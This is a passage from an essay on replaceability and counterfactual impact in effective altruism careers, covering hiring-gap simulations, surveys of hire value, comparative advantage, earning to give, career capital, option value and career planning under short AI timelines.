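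Todd's next part was *ability that pay doesn't reflect*. British hospital consultants are on a standard salary scale, although some surgeons seem much better than others, so a very good surgeon does extra good that their salary doesn't reflect. The last part was *spillovers*, which his thesis had called the Iteration Effect. They matter most when you take a job that another altruist would have taken, and Todd thought you could ignore them if your field does far more good than the work people would otherwise do.

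He didn't combine the parts into a formula, but supply and demand are closely tied to spillovers, because if you add 0.4 of a worker you also displace 0.6. Suppose your direct impact is 100 lives, one more worker in your field saves 60 because of diminishing returns, and you are no better than the people you displace. Your counterfactual impact is then:

| Share of a worker you add | Displaced worker saves 0 elsewhere | Displaced worker saves 30 | Displaced worker saves 60 |
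|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed number of posts) | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 1 (nobody displaced) | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If displaced workers do as much good elsewhere as one more worker does in your field, the elasticities make no difference. Todd argued similarly in the interview that you either do all of the job's good, because nobody else would have done it, or free somebody else for other work. Koehler objected that there might be only a hundred good posts in the world and you might be taking the last one. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable, but added that the displaced person could always earn to give.

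He concluded that replaceability might reduce your impact by about half. He considered this small next to the other uncertainties in choosing a career, so he thought people should think more about the organisation and how well they would do the job. If replaceability halved the impact of every job, their order would stay the same. But the factor by which it multiplies impact could be close to 0 for one job and close to 1 for another, which can easily change which job is better.

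### First choices and second choices

Todd also said it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the next. His colleague Robert Wiblin had looked into this in 2019 with a spreadsheet of imaginary applicants, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?*. He wanted to know why employers with hundreds of applicants still hated to lose their favourite.

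If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. An employer who hires the second best therefore usually loses little. If a standard deviation is a fifth of average output, the best of 100 applicants does only about 5% more than the next. But ability may be log-normal, with most people unremarkable and a few many times better, as with incomes or academic citations. With Wiblin's log-normal distribution, the gap widens as more people apply, because a bigger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. A number called sigma sets how unequal the distribution is, and Wiblin found that at a sigma of 0.4 the gap stays the same however many people apply.

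He concluded that more competition can make the top candidate less replaceable. This is true of the absolute gap but not of the replaceability factor, which divides the gap by the top candidate's output. In a rough calculation with sigma at 1, going from 100 to 1,000 applicants widens the gap by more than half, but as a share of the top candidate's output it falls from about a third to a little over a quarter. With sigma at 0.4 and 100 applicants, that share is about a seventh.

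One organisation told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates. It was hiring ten people at once, and in the log-normal model the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. To account for employers misjudging applicants, Wiblin multiplied each applicant's true productivity by a random error, typically between 0.4 and 2.2. This shrank the gaps, because the applicant who seems best often isn't. He was unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Even where ability varies enormously in the population, it may vary much less among applicants, because people who would be terrible at a job don't apply and the most brilliant look for more senior jobs.

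In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders from organisations that build and support the effective altruism movement. They estimated how much money would make up for taking their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

| | Junior | Senior |
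|---|---|---|
| First choice over second, mean | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice over second, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| Filling the post over leaving it empty, mean | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Filling the post ÷ first choice over second, median ratio | 5 | 4 |

Going by the means, about a third of a hire's value is lost if the second choice takes the job. But a few very high answers can pull up a mean, and the median ratios suggest a smaller loss of a fifth for junior jobs and a quarter for senior ones.

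Earlier surveys produced values of over $1 million for a junior employee and $7 million for a senior one, but those questions were about losing an existing employee for three years and made no allowance for a replacement. The newer figures are also shaky. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some said afterwards that they had felt rushed, and their valuations typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. People who have just chosen somebody may also exaggerate how much better their choice was than the alternatives.

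The median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be about what such a hire costs. If so, some organisations would do equally well leaving the post empty when their first choice declines. Nobody would then do the work, but the organisation could spend the money on something else.

All these figures compare you only with the runner-up, as the Simple Analysis does. In 2022, Erich Grunewald tested how far that comparison misleads people. He simulated pairs of fields in which the most talented people get the jobs where talent matters most, placed a random worker in each, and calculated which field that worker should choose, repeating this 10,000 times. One field had 1,000 people competing for 100 jobs, and the other had 100 people competing for 10. Counting the effect of everyone moving down a place favoured the larger field 49% of the time. Comparing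 the worker only with the runner-up favoured it 26% of the time, because people in a small field are further apart in ability and so seem harder to replace.

Grunewald's own proposal, borrowed from baseball statistics, was to compare yourself with the person who is only just good enough to get a job in the field. This method favoured the big field 53% of the time, much closer to the full count. But the two methods could still have chosen differently in individual runs, and tossing a coin would have come just as close. Grunewald also assumed that people who don't get a job do no good at all, which leaves out spillovers outside the field. He gave only a 15% chance that people would have noticeably more impact if they used his method.

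### Too many applicants?

By 2020 Todd wanted to stop calling problems *talent-constrained*, meaning that they would gain more from another suitable worker than from more money. He thought the shortage was in particular skills. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had reported more than 100 applicants with very strong CVs in one hiring round. It tried out 12 people and hired 5, although it could easily have paid for more.

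In July 2025, Siobhan Ball questioned in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* whether there was a talent shortage at all. She had applied for about 25 jobs since January, and each had attracted hundreds of applicants, one more than 1,200. She argued that most were ordinary jobs in areas like marketing and fundraising that plenty of applicants could do well, so months of tests and interviews wasted money. She also warned that a movement that keeps urging people to apply for jobs it doesn't have could start to look like a pyramid scheme.

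One commenter replied that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications would have been hopeless, many of them filled in automatically. An 80,000 Hours staff member said her own five hiring rounds had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants. Another said the problems the movement works on needed more people, even if the movement itself had enough. That may well be true, but it doesn't help someone who has been told to apply to the movement's own organisations.

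A commenter who publishes job adverts for animal charities had better evidence of a shortage. She classed about 380 of the 3,000 jobs advertised from 2021 to 2024 as high-impact. Employers had to readvertise 18% of those, but only 2.5% of the rest, as you would expect if good candidates are hard to replace. However, her definition of high-impact jobs included a shortage of the relevant skills, so some of the difference follows from the definition.

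Ball dismissed the 2024 survey as having only seven respondents, but that was the size of a smaller survey Rethink Priorities ran alongside it. The figures she objected to came from the 25 people at the forum. Her suspicion that they might all share the same assumptions was more reasonable.

A commenter called Jason argued that the estimate of one third should be a good deal lower, especially for junior jobs. Taken literally, the estimate means that an organisation with three posts to fill would be as happy with its two best candidates and one post unfilled as with the next three. He found that hard to believe of most jobs. He also doubted that employers can reliably tell who is best, since even the SAT, a long and carefully designed American admissions test, has too much measurement error to pick out the best student in a good group.

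David Moss, who co-wrote the report on the 2024 survey, said that there were tens or hundreds of people he would be keen to hire as researchers, but that it was much harder to find anyone who could develop and carry out a research strategy without supervision. This fits 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), for which Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety. The leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The published results don't compare first and second choices, so the 2024 figures are still more useful for estimating replaceability.

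If Moss is right, one more junior researcher mostly displaces another, and the good she adds depends largely on what the rejected candidates do next. There is little evidence about this. High Impact Professionals reported in 2025 that its directory of job-seekers listed more than 200 people who had nearly been hired by one of over 40 organisations. It hadn't heard of any of them being hired through the directory, though most had joined only that year and news of hires often takes months or years to arrive. One person who replied to Ball had three PhDs and had applied unsuccessfully for almost 50 jobs in two years. Candidates like him may still do a lot of good in government or a university, or by giving money away, but nobody in the dispute had checked what they went on to do.

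## Comparative advantage, career capital and option value: the advice from 2015 to 2026

What a rejected candidate does next matters more to you when the two of you want the same things, because you would count her later work as a gain too. From 2016 Todd rebuilt much of 80,000 Hours' advice around this point. He called the older approach "single-player" thinking, which means picking your best option on the assumption that nobody else will change what they do. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, which he published in 2018 and later updated, puts a sum with three terms in its place:

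your impact = good done in the job − the part that would have happened anyway + good done by the people you free up

The last term is the Iteration Effect from Todd's thesis, limited to a single step. He found that people in the effective altruism movement often made the subtraction but forgot to add this term. He admitted that 80,000 Hours also leaves it out of its own impact figures, to be cautious. You can safely leave it out only if the person you free up has other aims and would do little that you value.

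80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) gives an example of what can happen when candidates overlook what their replacement would otherwise be doing. 80,000 Hours was hiring a researcher, and several candidates stayed away because they thought they would be replaceable. Robert Wiblin took the job. He was probably better at it than they would have been, so they were right to stay away if only performance in that job mattered. But Wiblin had to stop running the Centre for Effective Altruism, someone from the Global Priorities Project spent half his time filling in there, and that project then had to look for a new director. If one of those candidates had taken the job, both organisations would have kept their leaders.

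Even people who accept the third term can overlook it. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a chain of replacements in which one software developer's choice of job improves three charities. Yet its author wrote in the comments that if someone else would have done your job equally well, you have no counterfactual impact. That is true only if the people further down the chain do nothing more useful than they otherwise would have.

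### Comparative advantage

Suppose Ana and Ben share a goal, and a charity they both admire has one research post. Whoever doesn't take it will earn to give.

| | Good done in research | Good done by donating |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both, and she does more good in research than by donating. Yet if she takes the post, the total is 10 + 2 = 12, and if she earns while Ben does the research, it is 8 + 6 = 14. Moving from research to earning costs Ana 2 and would cost Ben 4. She gives up less, so earning is her *comparative advantage*, and research is his. (If the charity could hire both of them, they should both do research, for a total of 16.)

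Comparing Ana with the runner-up happens to give the right answer here, since she would add only 4 by taking the research job instead of Ben. Now suppose Ben could do 5 units of good by donating instead of 2. Ana would still add only 4 in research, which looks worse than the 8 she could do by donating. But the best total is now 15, with Ana in research and Ben earning, against 14 the other way round. The comparison with the runner-up gives the wrong answer because it ignores what Ben would do if Ana took the job.

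Comparative advantage also depends on Ben being willing to switch roles. If he is going to earn regardless of what Ana does, she should take the research post, for a total of 12 instead of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) limits the idea to groups whose members respond to one another's choices. The roles must also depend on each other or have diminishing returns, and the group's skills should be a poor match for its needs. Todd thought effective altruism at least partly met these conditions. It had more good philosophers and software engineers than it could easily use, and too few people who could run an office.

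Todd had used the idea himself in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a colleague called Matt each considered either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the better earner, so they divided the roles that way, even though earning might have been the option where Todd himself could do more good.

That case is unusually easy because it involves only two jobs and two people who knew each other. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* objects that such cases are rare, and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. The objection is a good one. To judge your personal fit, meaning how well you would perform compared with others who might do the job, you need to know roughly where you stand in one field. Judging your comparative advantage also requires knowing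 how good everyone else would be at all of their options. Todd more or less conceded this, advising people to start with the job in which they would do most good on their own and to depart from it only as far as they had evidence about the others.

### Sharing the credit

Counterfactual impact calculations can also mislead a group deciding what to fund. *Doing good together* gives a hypothetical example in which GiveWell researches charities, The Life You Can Save promotes them, and together they raise $10. Neither would have raised anything alone, so each has a counterfactual impact of $10. Each asks donors for $6 to cover its costs. Paying $6 for that impact looks worthwhile, but donors who fund both organisations spend $12 to raise $10.

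Both groups calculated correctly, but each figure measures what would happen if that group alone stopped work. A donor who funds both needs to know what would happen if both stopped, so Todd suggested treating them as one organisation with one budget. The single-player calculation can also understate impact. If two people recruit donors, and each would have recruited the other's, neither gets any credit under this calculation.

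Donors can get stuck in a similar way when each tries to give only where nobody else will. They all wait, and the charity's managers spend months raising money that several people were willing to give. Todd recommended that interested donors share the cost in proportion to how much each gives in a year.

This is still counterfactual reasoning, applied to several people at once. In practice it led Todd back towards ordinary advice. He told readers to be honest and helpful, specialise, and worry less about replaceability.

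### Money against talent

Earning to give became less prominent in 80,000 Hours' advice at about the same time. In July 2015, the month of Todd's correction, MacAskill asked the 80,000 Hours team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. 80,000 Hours published four answers: 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill explained that the organisation had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy, and he regretted not foreseeing how firmly the idea would stick. He still thought that far too few people outside the movement considered earning to give.

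His main reason was that money had become less scarce. Organisations said they were shorter of talent than of funds, and the foundation Good Ventures planned to give away billions of dollars over 30 to 40 years, so it needed people who could help spend the money well. In 2018 Todd wrote about a shortage of operations staff, and by 2020 he told Koehler he thought the movement lacked particular skills and the managers to make use of new recruits. Over about eight years, the main shortage had shifted from money to talent, and then to specific skills and organisations' capacity to absorb people.

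Direct workers still need someone to pay them. In his article on comparative advantage, Todd imagines 60 people, each of whom costs $2 to employ. Thirty are strong candidates, who can each produce 3 units of good in direct work or donate $4. The other thirty can each produce 1 unit or donate $2. If the weaker thirty earn, their $60 pays for all the strong candidates, who produce 90 units. If 20 of the strong candidates earn instead, their $80 pays for the remaining 40 people, who produce only 60. The strong candidates should therefore do direct work, even though they would earn twice as much. For this reason, Todd thought a high salary was a poor argument for earning to give in a movement full of people who could earn one. Some of those already in direct work could have been donating over $500,000 a year.

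Jeff Kaufman, who had done the calculations about surgeons, was for years 80,000 Hours' example of an ordinary person who earns to give. He was a software engineer at Google, and in an 80,000 Hours article's illustration he earns $250,000 and gives away half. The article says this would pay several charity chief executives, but at its figure of $65,000 each, it would pay just under two. By the end of 2022, he and his wife, Julia Wise, had donated about $2 million over 13 years. About half went to charities GiveWell recommended, enough to save about 200 lives at a cautious estimate of $5,000 per life.

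Kaufman left Google that same year for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing a way to spot new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. The couple still give, but much less, and expect to do most of their good through their work. His earlier choice may still have been right, because he was able to give money when he may not have had such a good job to go to.

If you face the same choice and could donate $30,000 a year, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the organisations you most admire whether they would prefer the money or you. The wording matters because the answer depends on what the manager assumes would happen to the post without you. Say Ana, who is worth 10 to a charity, offers it either herself or a donation worth 8. A manager who assumes the post would otherwise stay empty will choose Ana, but one who remembers that Ben could fill it will take the money and hire him. Todd's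 2018 article deals with this by adding questions about how good the other candidates are and what they would do if they didn't get the job. You have a stronger reason to take the job if they have better alternatives.

80,000 Hours now says that earning to give is not usually the best way to have an impact, but that some readers should shortlist it. It suits people who are good at a well-paid job and have no equally good direct option, or who want to stay where they are. It is also a useful baseline, because you can estimate what you would achieve by donating from the best-paid harmless job you would enjoy, and then ask whether a direct job would do more.

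The growth of AI companies may change the calculation again. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd said that new funders had entered AI safety in the previous couple of years, and that a good new organisation could raise a lot of money quickly. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which he said was probably worth tens of billions of dollars. If large donors already fund every project above some standard, your $1,000 mostly saves them $1,000, which they then spend on something near the bottom of their list. More money lowers that standard, so each further donation does less good.

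But the founders won't sell all their shares at once, so a donation made before their money arrives could be worth more than the same donation afterwards. *Doing good together* also argues for a wider range of donors, because one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supplied most of the movement's money. Todd still thinks AI safety can use more money. His example is METR, which measures how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. He said METR had about 30 excellent projects in mind and enough staff for one or two of them in the next quarter. More money would help it buy computing power and compete for engineers with companies that pay enormous salaries.

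### Career capital

*Career capital* means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that let you do more good later. 80,000 Hours thought in 2015 that graduates with no clear plan should build career capital that would be useful in any career. MacAskill often recommended management consulting, which gave people a network, a business education and a line on their CV, and paid well enough for them to donate in the meantime.

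By 2018 Todd thought this had gone too far. *Doing good together* admits that promoting "flexible career capital" had sent people into prestigious general jobs, such as consulting and software engineering, when they could have become experts on the most pressing problems. It recommends being willing to spend several more years on specialist training than you otherwise would. One of its examples is Gregory Lewis, who used his medical training in research on biological catastrophes, where few of his colleagues had a medical background.

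In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo favoured building real expertise before applying for direct work. He was very uncertain, but guessed that in many cases people would then be over ten times as valuable as they had been as new graduates. He also raised the worry that other people would have filled the jobs by then.

The opportunity cost of training is the good you could have done in those years. Suppose three years of training would double your output. If you have *T* years left, you can produce 1 unit a year for all of them, or nothing for three years and then 2 a year. Training wins if 2(*T* − 3) is greater than *T*, which means that *T* must be more than six years, including the training. More generally, *t* years of training that multiply your output by *m* pay off if

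*T* > *mt* ÷ (*m* − 1)

If three years of training made you ten times as productive, as Ngo thought possible, you would need only three years and four months.

Todd used the same kind of sum in *Your Biggest Lever* to argue that people who expect AI to transform the world soon should still invest in themselves. He said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, and so was worth it even for someone planning over five years. Breaking even actually takes six years, one of training and five of work. Over five years, you would do the equivalent of 4.8 years' work at your original rate instead of 5. His conclusion still holds for people who can improve by much more than 20% in a year, and he thought many could, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

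### Option value

*Option value* is the value of being able to change course when you learn more. Suppose a specialised path will do 10 units of good if a certain problem turns out to be important and 2 if it doesn't, and you think the chances are equal. Its expected value is 6. A flexible path does 8 units either way, because you can switch to whichever problem proves important. Specialising has the higher expected value only if you are more than 75% confident that the problem is important.

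Donations are a very flexible way of doing good because a donor can quickly switch causes. MacAskill made this argument about uncertainty in 2014, and 80,000 Hours still recommends earning to give for people who are very unsure which problems matter most. It adds that many direct jobs are flexible too, since someone who learns to manage a biosecurity charity could probably manage a climate change charity.

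Todd's case for specialising was that a community of experts can do more than a community of people who are all keeping their options open. Spreading the bets doesn't establish this by itself. If two people specialise in different problems, and exactly one of the problems turns out to matter, they produce 12 units between them for certain, while two flexible people produce 16. Specialists come out ahead only if flexible people are worth less than that, which they may well be once a group has plenty of them and no one who understands, say, burial customs. (Anthropologists who did were important in the fight against Ebola.)

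A group has more to gain from exploring than one person does. If you try an unfamiliar career for two years and it goes badly, you have lost that time, but everyone you tell can avoid the same mistake. Todd guessed that the movement should put between 5% and 30% of its resources into finding things out, and suspected that it was spending less.

### Careers and short AI timelines

In 2025 80,000 Hours shifted its main focus to advanced AI, and in May 2026 Todd published a rewritten version of its book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on May 7, he described three timelines. In the fastest, AI takes over AI research within a couple of years and leads by about 2030 to artificial general intelligence, which can do almost any job people do at a computer. In the middle one, chip shortages and other bottlenecks delay automated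 research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades. He later called this timeline increasingly unlikely.

Todd argued that young people should generally aim at the middle timeline. A student who has just started college can do little before 2029, whereas somebody with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. People who are already well placed can concentrate on the fastest timeline, since the world will be least prepared for it.

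The best time to stop preparing is when your ability to help, multiplied by the value of the opportunities, is highest. He instead pictured two curves, one for your growing ability and one for the shrinking opportunities, and put your best year where they cross. If another year would make you 50% more able while the opportunities became 30% less valuable, waiting is better, because 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. If it would make you only 20% more able, acting now is better, because 1.2 × 0.7 is 0.84. Nobody can measure either number well, but the rule explains why the same forecast can be a reason for one person to study and for another to start work.

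Todd said that AI safety needs more than technical researchers. Organisations had told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people for management, HR, accounting, communications, policy and government work. Some people had moved into such jobs within months, though he warned that many attract a lot of applicants. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), he recommended moving repeatedly to whatever AI can't yet do. Short timelines therefore affect option value in two ways, by leaving less time to use what you learn from exploring and by making it more likely that you will have to switch.

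People who can't change jobs can still donate, explain the risks to others, or build political support for a pause in AI development. Todd found it odd that many people who think AI is the most pressing problem donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought the returns to money and to work would have to differ enormously between two fields to justify working in one and donating to the other. But they may differ a good deal if AI safety is going to receive tens of billions of dollars. Being able to send money to a different cause from your own was also one of MacAskill's original reasons for earning to give.

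Replaceability is still part of the advice, mostly as a reason to lower an estimate. Todd told EconTalk (2026) that a doctor adds less than it seems, partly because someone else would have taken the place at medical school. In his book, he estimates that a British doctor saves about one life for every ten years of work, which is about four over a career. Lewis's estimate is one or two for somebody who hasn't started training. Todd thinks his own figure could be off by a factor of ten.

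He also discussed David Nalin, a doctor who worked in refugee camps and found that drinking water with the right amounts of sugar and salt could save people with cholera almost as well as a drip. Todd said that someone else would have discovered this eventually, so Nalin can't take credit for all the lives it has saved. If the treatment saved a million people a year for fifty years, and would have arrived one year later without Nalin, his replaceability factor would be only 0.02, but he would still have saved a million lives.
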